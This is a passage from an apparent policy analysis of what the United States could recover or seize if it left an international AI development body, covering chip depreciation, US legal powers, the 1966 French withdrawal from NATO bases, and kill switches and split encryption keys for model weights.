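Chips last longer than the four-year average life in the worked example suggests. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. At a supercomputing centre in Illinois, technicians replaced six of 1,056 newer Nvidia chips, an annual rate of 0.36% for one type and 0.82% for the other. The 0.82% figure comes from only 146 days of use, and a training run for a frontier model might strain the chips more. Even so, nearly all the American hardware would probably still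 work after five years.

Most large cloud companies now write servers off over five or six years, up from three or four, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it was retiring early.

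The investor Michael Burry estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper doesn't think the useful lives that companies assign to their machines are unreasonable, because each company is supposed to estimate how long it will use a machine, and companies have different plans. The members of an AI body therefore have some freedom in choosing a depreciation schedule, and a departing member may suspect the others of choosing one that suits them.

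A chip's value also depends on the purpose of the valuation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes a chip's book value from the cash it will earn for its owner, the price a buyer would pay, and the cost of buying the same computing power today. A chip can be obsolete by the last measure while it is still running. A departing government planning its own programme should probably care most about this replacement cost, because that is what it would otherwise have to spend.

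Epoch AI finds that the computing performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. The table applies this rate to the $5 billion of hardware on American soil and compares the result with book value. The last two rows apply the higher and lower estimates of falling costs to the $1 million of AI work.

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
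| Hardware: book value, four-year life | $3.75 billion | $1.25 billion | Nothing |
| Hardware: book value, six-year life | $4.17 billion | $2.50 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Hardware: cost of the same computing power in new chips | $3.36 billion | $1.51 billion | $0.68 billion |
| Model: cost of the same work, falling 13-fold a year | $77,000 | $455 | Under $3 |
| Model: cost of the same work, falling five-fold a year | $200,000 | $8,000 | $320 |

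The five-year figures extend trends beyond the period that anyone has measured. Epoch's range for chips is 36% to 66% a year, which would put the three-year replacement cost between about $1.1 billion and $2.0 billion. The estimate uses the chips' theoretical performance and leaves out networking, power equipment and cooling, which may hold their value better. A government's losses would also depend heavily on when it left, because performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation.

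If the United States had an option to buy the machines back at book value, the price would depend on the depreciation schedule. After three years it would pay $2.5 billion under a six-year schedule, about $1 billion more than the roughly $1.5 billion that equivalent new machines would cost. Under a four-year schedule it would pay $1.25 billion. If the body also paid the United States for its share under INTELSAT's formula, the schedule would hardly matter, because a longer one would raise that payment by slightly more than it raised the price. The United States would then pay a net $160 million under the six-year schedule and $210 million under the four-year one.

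Old chips are more useful to a departing government than an old model, because they can run newer models. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of AI has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computing, so much of the gain must come from better models and software. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, similarly argues that software can keep old hardware productive. Recovered machines could serve a government's own users for years.

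Getting the American hardware back would not return the United States to the frontier of training. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, several hundred times what it would cost to replace that hardware after three years.

### What comes back with a laboratory

In the worked example, the United States kept title to the laboratory site, so it can recover the land and buildings when the lease ends. Land and buildings keep their value far better than the machines inside. If the body bought a data centre outright, its accounts should list the building and the chips separately, as international accounting standards require for major components. American standards don't require this, according to Cooper. If the body treated a $5 billion data centre as a single asset with a ten-year life, its accounts would value it at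 $3.5 billion after three years, however obsolete the chips had become.

A working laboratory also needs contracts for electricity, maintenance and software, which would be in the body's name. The United States could get an empty building and then have to compete with other buyers for power. The lease could oblige the body to offer these contracts to the United States, but the suppliers would also have to agree, ideally when they first signed.

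Data raise the same problem as weights, because both sides can have a copy. Data can be harder to hand over than weights, since a publisher that licensed its archive to the body may not have licensed it to any government, and privacy law may restrict the transfer of personal records.

A state can't reclaim staff whom the body employs. Its researchers could go home, stay, or take a job with a company. Home institutions still employ the researchers they second to the body and can end the secondment. A state that lends its scientists this way would get at least some of them back, though they could still resign.

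Persuading the others to follow might be difficult. MacAskill thinks an international project would attract leading American researchers who are reluctant to work for a government project, and foreign researchers who worry about helping the United States dominate AI. Both groups would have reasons to stay with the body. A new government could forbid its citizens to work there, but that would hurt the body without staffing the American laboratory.

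After a US withdrawal, American researchers would keep what they had learned from colleagues at the body, and those colleagues would keep what they had learned about American training methods. Under the 1964 NATO agreement, people with access to atomic information have a final interview that reminds them of their continuing duty to protect it. A similar duty could stop a researcher from passing American methods to outsiders, but it wouldn't stop the body's staff from using those methods in the next model. A term forbidding this would be very hard to enforce.

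| Asset | What the state can get back | What stays behind | Best available legal term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed weights | Nothing it lacks, since it kept a copy; at best, deletion of the body's copy | Any copy that inspectors miss | A deletion right that applies when the contributor leaves, with encrypted storage and a record of every copy |
| Model trained further | A copy | The body's copy and, usually, title | A right to a copy on withdrawal, with agreed limits on its use |
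| Chips at home | Working machines, worth perhaps 30% of their cost after three years | Models and data produced on them | A loan with title kept |
| Chips abroad | The machines after removal, or money | The power supply and building they ran in | A loan that lists serial numbers and sets a removal date |
| Land and buildings | The whole site | Equipment the body installed, unless the lease covers it | A lease that ends on withdrawal |
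| Contracts | Those the suppliers will transfer | The rest | Advance consent to transfer, in each supply contract |
| Data | A copy, where licences and privacy law allow | The body's copy | A licence that names the state as well as the body |
| Staff | Seconded staff who don't resign | Anyone who prefers the body | Secondment |
| Know-how | What its own people learned | What everyone else learned | A duty of secrecy that outlasts the agreement |

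## Could a later government seize what stands on its own soil?

A government with no right of return might still take the machines, because they are inside its borders. In the worked example, half of the AI body's hardware is in the United States. It cost $5 billion, of which the other members paid $2.4 billion. A President acting alone could remove the body's legal protection, freeze its American property and stop the machines from leaving the country. The government would normally need an act of Congress to own and run the machines, and it would probably have to pay for them.

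| Route | What a President can do alone | What needs Congress | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the body's immunity | All of it | Nothing | Access for courts and inspectors, but no title |
| Emergency powers | Freeze the body's property | Confiscation, except in or after an armed conflict or attack | A halt to the body's work; the government can't use the machines either |
| Export controls | Require licences for chips and model weights | Nothing | Machines and files that can't lawfully leave |
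| Compulsory purchase | Start proceedings for land, if Congress has authorized and funded the purchase | Power to take chips, and the money | Title, at market price |
| A new statute | Propose it and sign it | All the rest | A law that overrides the charter in American courts |

### What a President can do alone

An international body's protection under American statute depends heavily on the President. Once the President designates a body by executive order under the International Organizations Immunities Act, its property is immune from search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The body also has the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government, but since a 2019 Supreme Court decision this immunity has not covered most commercial disputes.

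A President can grant this status quickly. In January 2026 Trump gave it to the Board of Peace, which he had set up to oversee his plan for Gaza. *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Federal Register, 2026) rests on his own finding that the Board qualified.

Under the act, a President can just as easily withdraw any of the protections, or revoke the designation altogether, because the body has abused them "or for any other reason". The act also covers only bodies in which the United States participates, so leaving the body might end the protection even without an order.

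The Code lists eleven bodies whose designations presidents have revoked, and all of them seem to have closed, finished their work or given way to a successor. Revoking a designation to prepare for a seizure would therefore be new. But presidents have sometimes designated a body without granting it immunity from search and confiscation, the protection that matters most here. Ronald Reagan did this with Interpol, the international police organization, in 1983, and Interpol got that immunity only in 2009.

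Revoking the body's designation would not give the government title to the chips, but it would make it harder for the body to defend its claim to them, because the same act gives a designated body the capacity to own property and to sue. A court might still recognize the body's legal personality based on its charter, or let the other member states sue.

A President could also freeze the body's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Act lets the President block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Trump used this power in the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). The order allows sanctions on the court's staff and on people who work with it, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' page on a lawsuit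 against the order, *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al*. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit let sanctions on a UN official take effect, according to *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect* by the American Center for Law and Justice, which had filed a brief supporting the government.

If a President froze the AI body's property, power companies and repair firms could no longer deal with it, and its American data centres would soon shut down. The body would still own the chips, and the government couldn't run them either. The chips would lose about $104 million in book value each month.

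Confiscation under the act is much harder. Congress added that power in 2001, but a President can use it only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only against those who planned, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. Congress had to pass a separate law in 2024 before a President could confiscate Russian state assets in the United States.

A freeze is therefore mainly useful for bargaining. Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets in November 1979, and releasing them was part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran in January 1981. But chips lose value much faster than money during a long negotiation.

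Export controls would help the United States keep the machines if the other members tried to ship them home. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send advanced chips abroad. In January 2025 it issued a rule that extended controls to the weights of the most capable closed models, though the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The controls can also apply when a foreign employee gains access to controlled technology inside the United States. A President could therefore stop the body's foreign staff from working with such technology at an American site, even without seizing the hardware. American courts have little power to review such decisions.

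A long-standing federal law already lets the government use any American patent or copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. A President could therefore use a training method that the body had patented, but could not use this law to make the body hand over a secret one.

A President could also send in federal officers without a statute authorizing it. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills this way in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later. Even if a court ruled that quickly against the seizure of an AI body's site, the body's staff might already have lost control of the weights stored there, and an order to return the building would not undo that.

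### What needs Congress

A government that takes property lawfully usually does so by compulsory purchase. Federal condemnation law lets the government acquire land quickly once Congress has authorized and funded the purchase. In suitable cases, title passes as soon as the government files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price, and the parties can dispute the amount later.

That procedure does not cover chips. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let a President requisition equipment for national defence, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Some statutes still let the government take over factories that refuse military orders, or take property in wartime, but they are poorly suited to a peacetime dispute over a data centre. A President who wanted the equipment as well as the building would probably need a new law.

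The Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation" if the body's machines counted as private property. Whether they would appears to be untested, but the Supreme Court has extended the protection to a Russian shipping company and to an American city, so an international body would have a good case. Compensation is normally the market value on the day of the taking. After three years that might be between $1.25 billion, the hardware's book value, and about $1.5 billion, its replacement cost.

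Congress could also pass a law transferring the data centres to the government despite the charter. In domestic courts, a clear statute prevails over an earlier treaty. The Supreme Court applied this later-in-time rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), where importers of Dominican sugar argued that a treaty entitled them to the duty-free terms given to Hawaiian sugar. The Court held that a treaty and a statute have equal rank, so if they conflict "the one last in date will control the other". The rule applies when the treaty is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation.

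Before applying the rule, judges try to read the two texts so that neither supersedes the other, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The Supreme Court has also limited the rule to cases where Congress clearly expressed its intent to override a treaty, as *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022) explains.

The Palestine Liberation Organization benefited from this caution in 1988. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 barred it from keeping an office in the United States, and the Justice Department asked a federal court in New York to close its mission to the United Nations. Judge Edmund Palmieri refused. He found that the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters obliged the United States not to impair the mission's work, and that the new act did not require its closure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Forbids U.S. to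 Close PLO Mission*. The government did not appeal.

A law aimed at an AI body's data centres would therefore have to name them, or state that it applied despite the charter. Congress could easily write this, but doing so would leave other countries in no doubt that the United States was breaking its word on purpose. The Heritage Foundation notes that neither a statute nor a treaty can override the Constitution's specific guarantees. Congress could therefore cancel the charter's protection, but the United States would still owe compensation if the Fifth Amendment applied.

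If the charter were not self-executing, the body would depend on whatever laws Congress had passed to carry it out, and a President who supported it could do little to add to those laws. George W. Bush once issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Supreme Court held that such a memorandum does not bind state courts unless Congress has authorized it, according to FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*.

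### What the other members could do

The body would still be protected under international law even if American law stopped protecting it. Charters and host state agreements usually forbid the host to confiscate a body's property, as Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA does. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, and *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* notes that the United States accepts this rule as customary international law. If the United States seized the machines in breach of such an agreement, it would have to return them or, if that were impossible, pay for the loss.

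The other members would have trouble finding a court to hear their case, though. American courts won't decide whether the United States has broken a treaty with another country, according to the Heritage Foundation. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the members could sue there only if the charter or another treaty provided for it, or if Washington agreed.

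An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice might be possible. In the dispute over the PLO mission, the UN General Assembly asked for one, and the court unanimously found that the United States had to submit the dispute to arbitration. A UN body or specialized agency could use this procedure, but an independent AI body would need the General Assembly's help. Foreign companies that had bought shares in the body might have a better remedy. Under the free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, for example, Korean investors can take some expropriation claims to arbitration.

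The members could retaliate without a judgment. The treaty plan published by Forethought lists threats that other countries could make to persuade the United States to join, and most would work equally well as punishment for a seizure. The members could stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines, or supply China instead. They could close their markets to American AI products or ban their citizens from working on American projects. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, which he thinks become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close.

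The most obvious response would be to keep the half of the hardware located abroad, which no American order could reach. At book value after three years, the United States would have gained the others' $0.6 billion share of the machines at home and lost its own $0.65 billion share of the machines abroad, a net loss of $50 million before any further retaliation.

The gain from a seizure also depends on the charter. If the charter used INTELSAT's formula, the United States would receive $1.04 billion in cash for leaving lawfully. A seizure would bring it machines worth $1.25 billion but probably forfeit the cash, so it would gain only $210 million more. If the charter, like ITER's, paid departing members nothing, a seizure would gain the full $1.25 billion. Members who fear a seizure therefore have a good reason to offer a fair payment for leaving lawfully.

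### What France paid for the allied bases

In 1966 France ordered its allies to leave military bases they had built on its soil. France later paid about a quarter of what the United States claimed.

President Charles de Gaulle wrote to President Lyndon Johnson on 7 March 1966 that France would recover full sovereignty over its territory and leave NATO's integrated command. The letters in *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* show that France expected to remain a party to the North Atlantic Treaty. A note of 29 March gave the allies until 1 April 1967 to move their headquarters and bases out, according to CVCE's *Political consultations on defence matters after France's withdrawal*.

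The United States had about 70,000 people in France, including families, and 820,000 tons of supplies. The military moved them within the year, but under pressure. According to *Movement of American Forces from France (Operation FRELOC)* (1968), by the congressional audit office GAO, a computer error made the Army lose track of $107 million worth of stock. By the time of the audit, the Army had found $32 million worth and expected to need five years to locate the rest. An AI body that had to remove its hardware quickly would need a much better inventory.

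France let its allies remove what they could carry. It kept about $750 million worth of fixed installations, including 46 new airfields and 1,200 miles of pipeline, according to Time's *France Adieu*.

Four bilateral agreements covered the American bases in France, and they ran for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty unless both sides agreed otherwise. Either side could also end one of the agreements two years after asking for a revision. The United States offered to use this procedure for all the bases, but France refused. In 1969 the United States claimed $378 million, on the principle that compensation should put it where it would have been if France had kept to the agreements. The Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975) gives the calculation.

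Of the claim, $276 million was for the remaining useful life of the facilities. American officials assumed that each installation would last 20 years from the year when half the spending on it was complete. They took the share of that life left after 1966, multiplied it by the original cost and adjusted for the rise in French construction prices. They then deducted the value of what the United States had sold or taken away. The other $102 million was the cost of moving out and closing the bases.

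France did not discuss the claim seriously until October 1972, although American officials raised it at least 22 times after 1969. It then offered 200 million francs, about $43 million, which it described as close to what the facilities were worth to France. The American figure was more than six times that, and the two governments were valuing the facilities for different users. By early 1975, at least four of the nine air bases on a list supplied to the committee had closed airfields.

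The United States asked for $200 million but was privately willing to accept $100 million. France proposed $100 million in November 1974, and the two presidents agreed to it in Martinique the following month. The United States sought payment over five years and expected no interest. It had promised slightly over a third of the net proceeds to the allies who had helped pay for the move, leaving it with less than $67 million. NATO's own claim was still unanswered in January 1975.

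A State Department official told the senators that without a political settlement the United States would probably have recovered nothing. In May 1966 France had changed its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction to exclude disputes over national defence. The United States had also given France $1.5 billion worth of military equipment, which France had to return when it no longer needed it for the agreed purposes. The United States could have used this obligation as leverage but seems not to have done so, as the Pentagon's witness knew of no attempt to bring it into the talks.

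If the United States seized the AI data centres on its soil and paid at the rate France did, the other members would get about $160 million for their $0.6 billion share of the machines (26 cents on the dollar), some eight years later. But France could argue that it had little use for the airfields, and an American government could hardly argue the same about chips it had seized for its own AI programme.

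Senators asked why the base agreements contained no formula for compensation. The State Department replied in writing that many such agreements require a host to pay for what remains when the agreement ends lawfully, but that a fixed price for breaking one could suggest that paying was as acceptable as complying. The founders of an AI body would face the same problem if they set a price for seizure.

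Even an agreed right to payment may not bring in much. After the Cold War, the United States handed back many bases in Europe and sought payment for the buildings. By 1994, according to GAO's *European Drawdown*, the United States had recovered only a small part of its estimated claims.

### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's plan relies on technology as well as law. It would place half the computing power outside the United States. To guard against an American takeover, it would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the data centres, and encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These two measures appear in the plan's summary but not in the draft treaty, so the founders would still have to agree on rules for using them.

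For the weights, MacAskill suggests a technique that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose three people are to share the secret number 7 so that any two of them can recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points are enough to draw the line and find the 7. One point fits countless lines, so a single holder learns nothing useful. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders from division by a large prime number, which removes any remaining clues.)

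The secret, s, would be the short key that decrypts the weights, not the weights themselves. Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so s would be the value at x = 0 of the curve y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵, where the other five coefficients are random. It takes six points to determine this curve.

Under this scheme, the United States would need five other founders to unlock a model, but any six of the other eight could unlock it without the United States. An American government that withdrew would be left with a useless share of the key, while the others could keep running the model, including whatever the United States had contributed to it.

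Like any encrypted storage, the scheme does little to protect a model while it is running. A government that took over a data centre then might be able to copy the weights from the machines' memory. Some chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but researchers with physical access to such hardware have repeatedly extracted secrets from it. The founders could also split a running model between sites in different countries, but it would run much more slowly.

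Splitting the weights also wouldn't remove the people who know how to train a similar model. Many of them would work for the project's contractors, which the American government could hire or regulate. Forethought, discussing INTELSAT as a model, suggests limiting what members share. INTELSAT gave its members all its technical information, but an AI project could give them only encrypted pieces of the weights. That would help protect against leaks to other countries, but much less against the country where the developers live.

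Kill switches have a different weakness, because the host controls the buildings. If a switch depends on a signal from abroad, soldiers could cut the cable before anyone sent it. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new digital permit from the founders would be more robust. With weekly permits, a government that seized a data centre could use the machines for a week at most, unless its engineers found a way round the lock.

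Manufacturers would have to build such locks into the chips. Nvidia, the largest supplier, publicly opposed the idea in August 2025, arguing that kill switches would help hackers.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them it takes to use a switch, which MacAskill's plan leaves open. Suppose any one founder could shut down the data centres, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake, in a quarrel or because someone had stolen its codes. Over three years, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 24%. Requiring six founders to act together would make such shutdowns very unlikely, but the United States could then escape a shutdown by winning over three of the others.

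The other members would probably use the switch if they could act in time. Once the United States had seized the machines, the others would have lost them already and would give up little more by disabling them. A President who understood this would expect to capture only disabled chips, and so might not seize them at all. The threat becomes less credible if the United States can retaliate with something worse.

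A switch would also complicate a lawful return. If the United States had lent its chips under a clause like the one proposed earlier, it would want the locks removed when the loan ended. A contribution agreement should therefore require the body to remove them, perhaps after the departing state had kept to its training limits for an agreed period.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might well refuse kill switches that foreign leaders could use. Under the gentler variant, each founding country would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. An American government could then keep the chips it owned on American soil without seizing anything.

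A later American government might plausibly want to seize the data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that in 2024 a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. A new government that wanted such a programme could see the body's American data centres as a quick way to start one.

### Making seizure costly for the owners' friends

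The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats expropriation as a risk to reduce from the start. In his "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The model has no international body that governments could leave, and the companies would operate under the laws of the country where they are based, most likely the United States.

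The model aims to give powerful people a reason to oppose a seizure. If politicians, wealthy investors and foreign governments all held shares, seizing the company's property would harm their investments too. Bostrom thinks that long-established habits of respecting property may hold up better than institutions invented for AGI. A foreign government might own up to, say, 20% of a company, which would also give a rival such as China a little less reason to race.

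The model includes several further safeguards:

- The company would use the legal structures with which multinational companies already protect themselves from expropriation.
- American leaders would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares, ideally in laws and treaties, and would repeat the promise from time to time.
- The company would place many of its data centres in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

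Bostrom also mentions a lock that would let a set number of key holders disable important hardware remotely, so this model and MacAskill's plan share some defences. They differ more in their legal protection. An American company would clearly have the Fifth Amendment's protection, and compensation would have to reflect the value of the whole business, including its models. A government that could take the body's hardware for $1.25 billion might have to pay hundreds of billions for a leading AI company.

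The promises would be weaker than the shares. A later Congress could repeal any law that protected the company, and under the later-in-time rule it could also override a treaty in American courts. In 2024 Congress passed a law that forced TikTok's Chinese parent to choose between selling the app and losing the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

A government could also control the company without seizing it. Bostrom's model leaves the host government free to block dangerous products, vet staff and halt the development of stronger AI models. A President who wanted the company to serve national ends could achieve much of that with these powers, and might owe shareholders little or nothing, because American courts are much less likely to award compensation for regulation than for taking property.

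A state other than the host could leave by selling its shares at the market price, without a vote, a notice period or a settlement of accounts. It would receive only money, but if AI companies had done well, the amount could be far more than INTELSAT's formula would pay, because the share price would reflect the value of the models.
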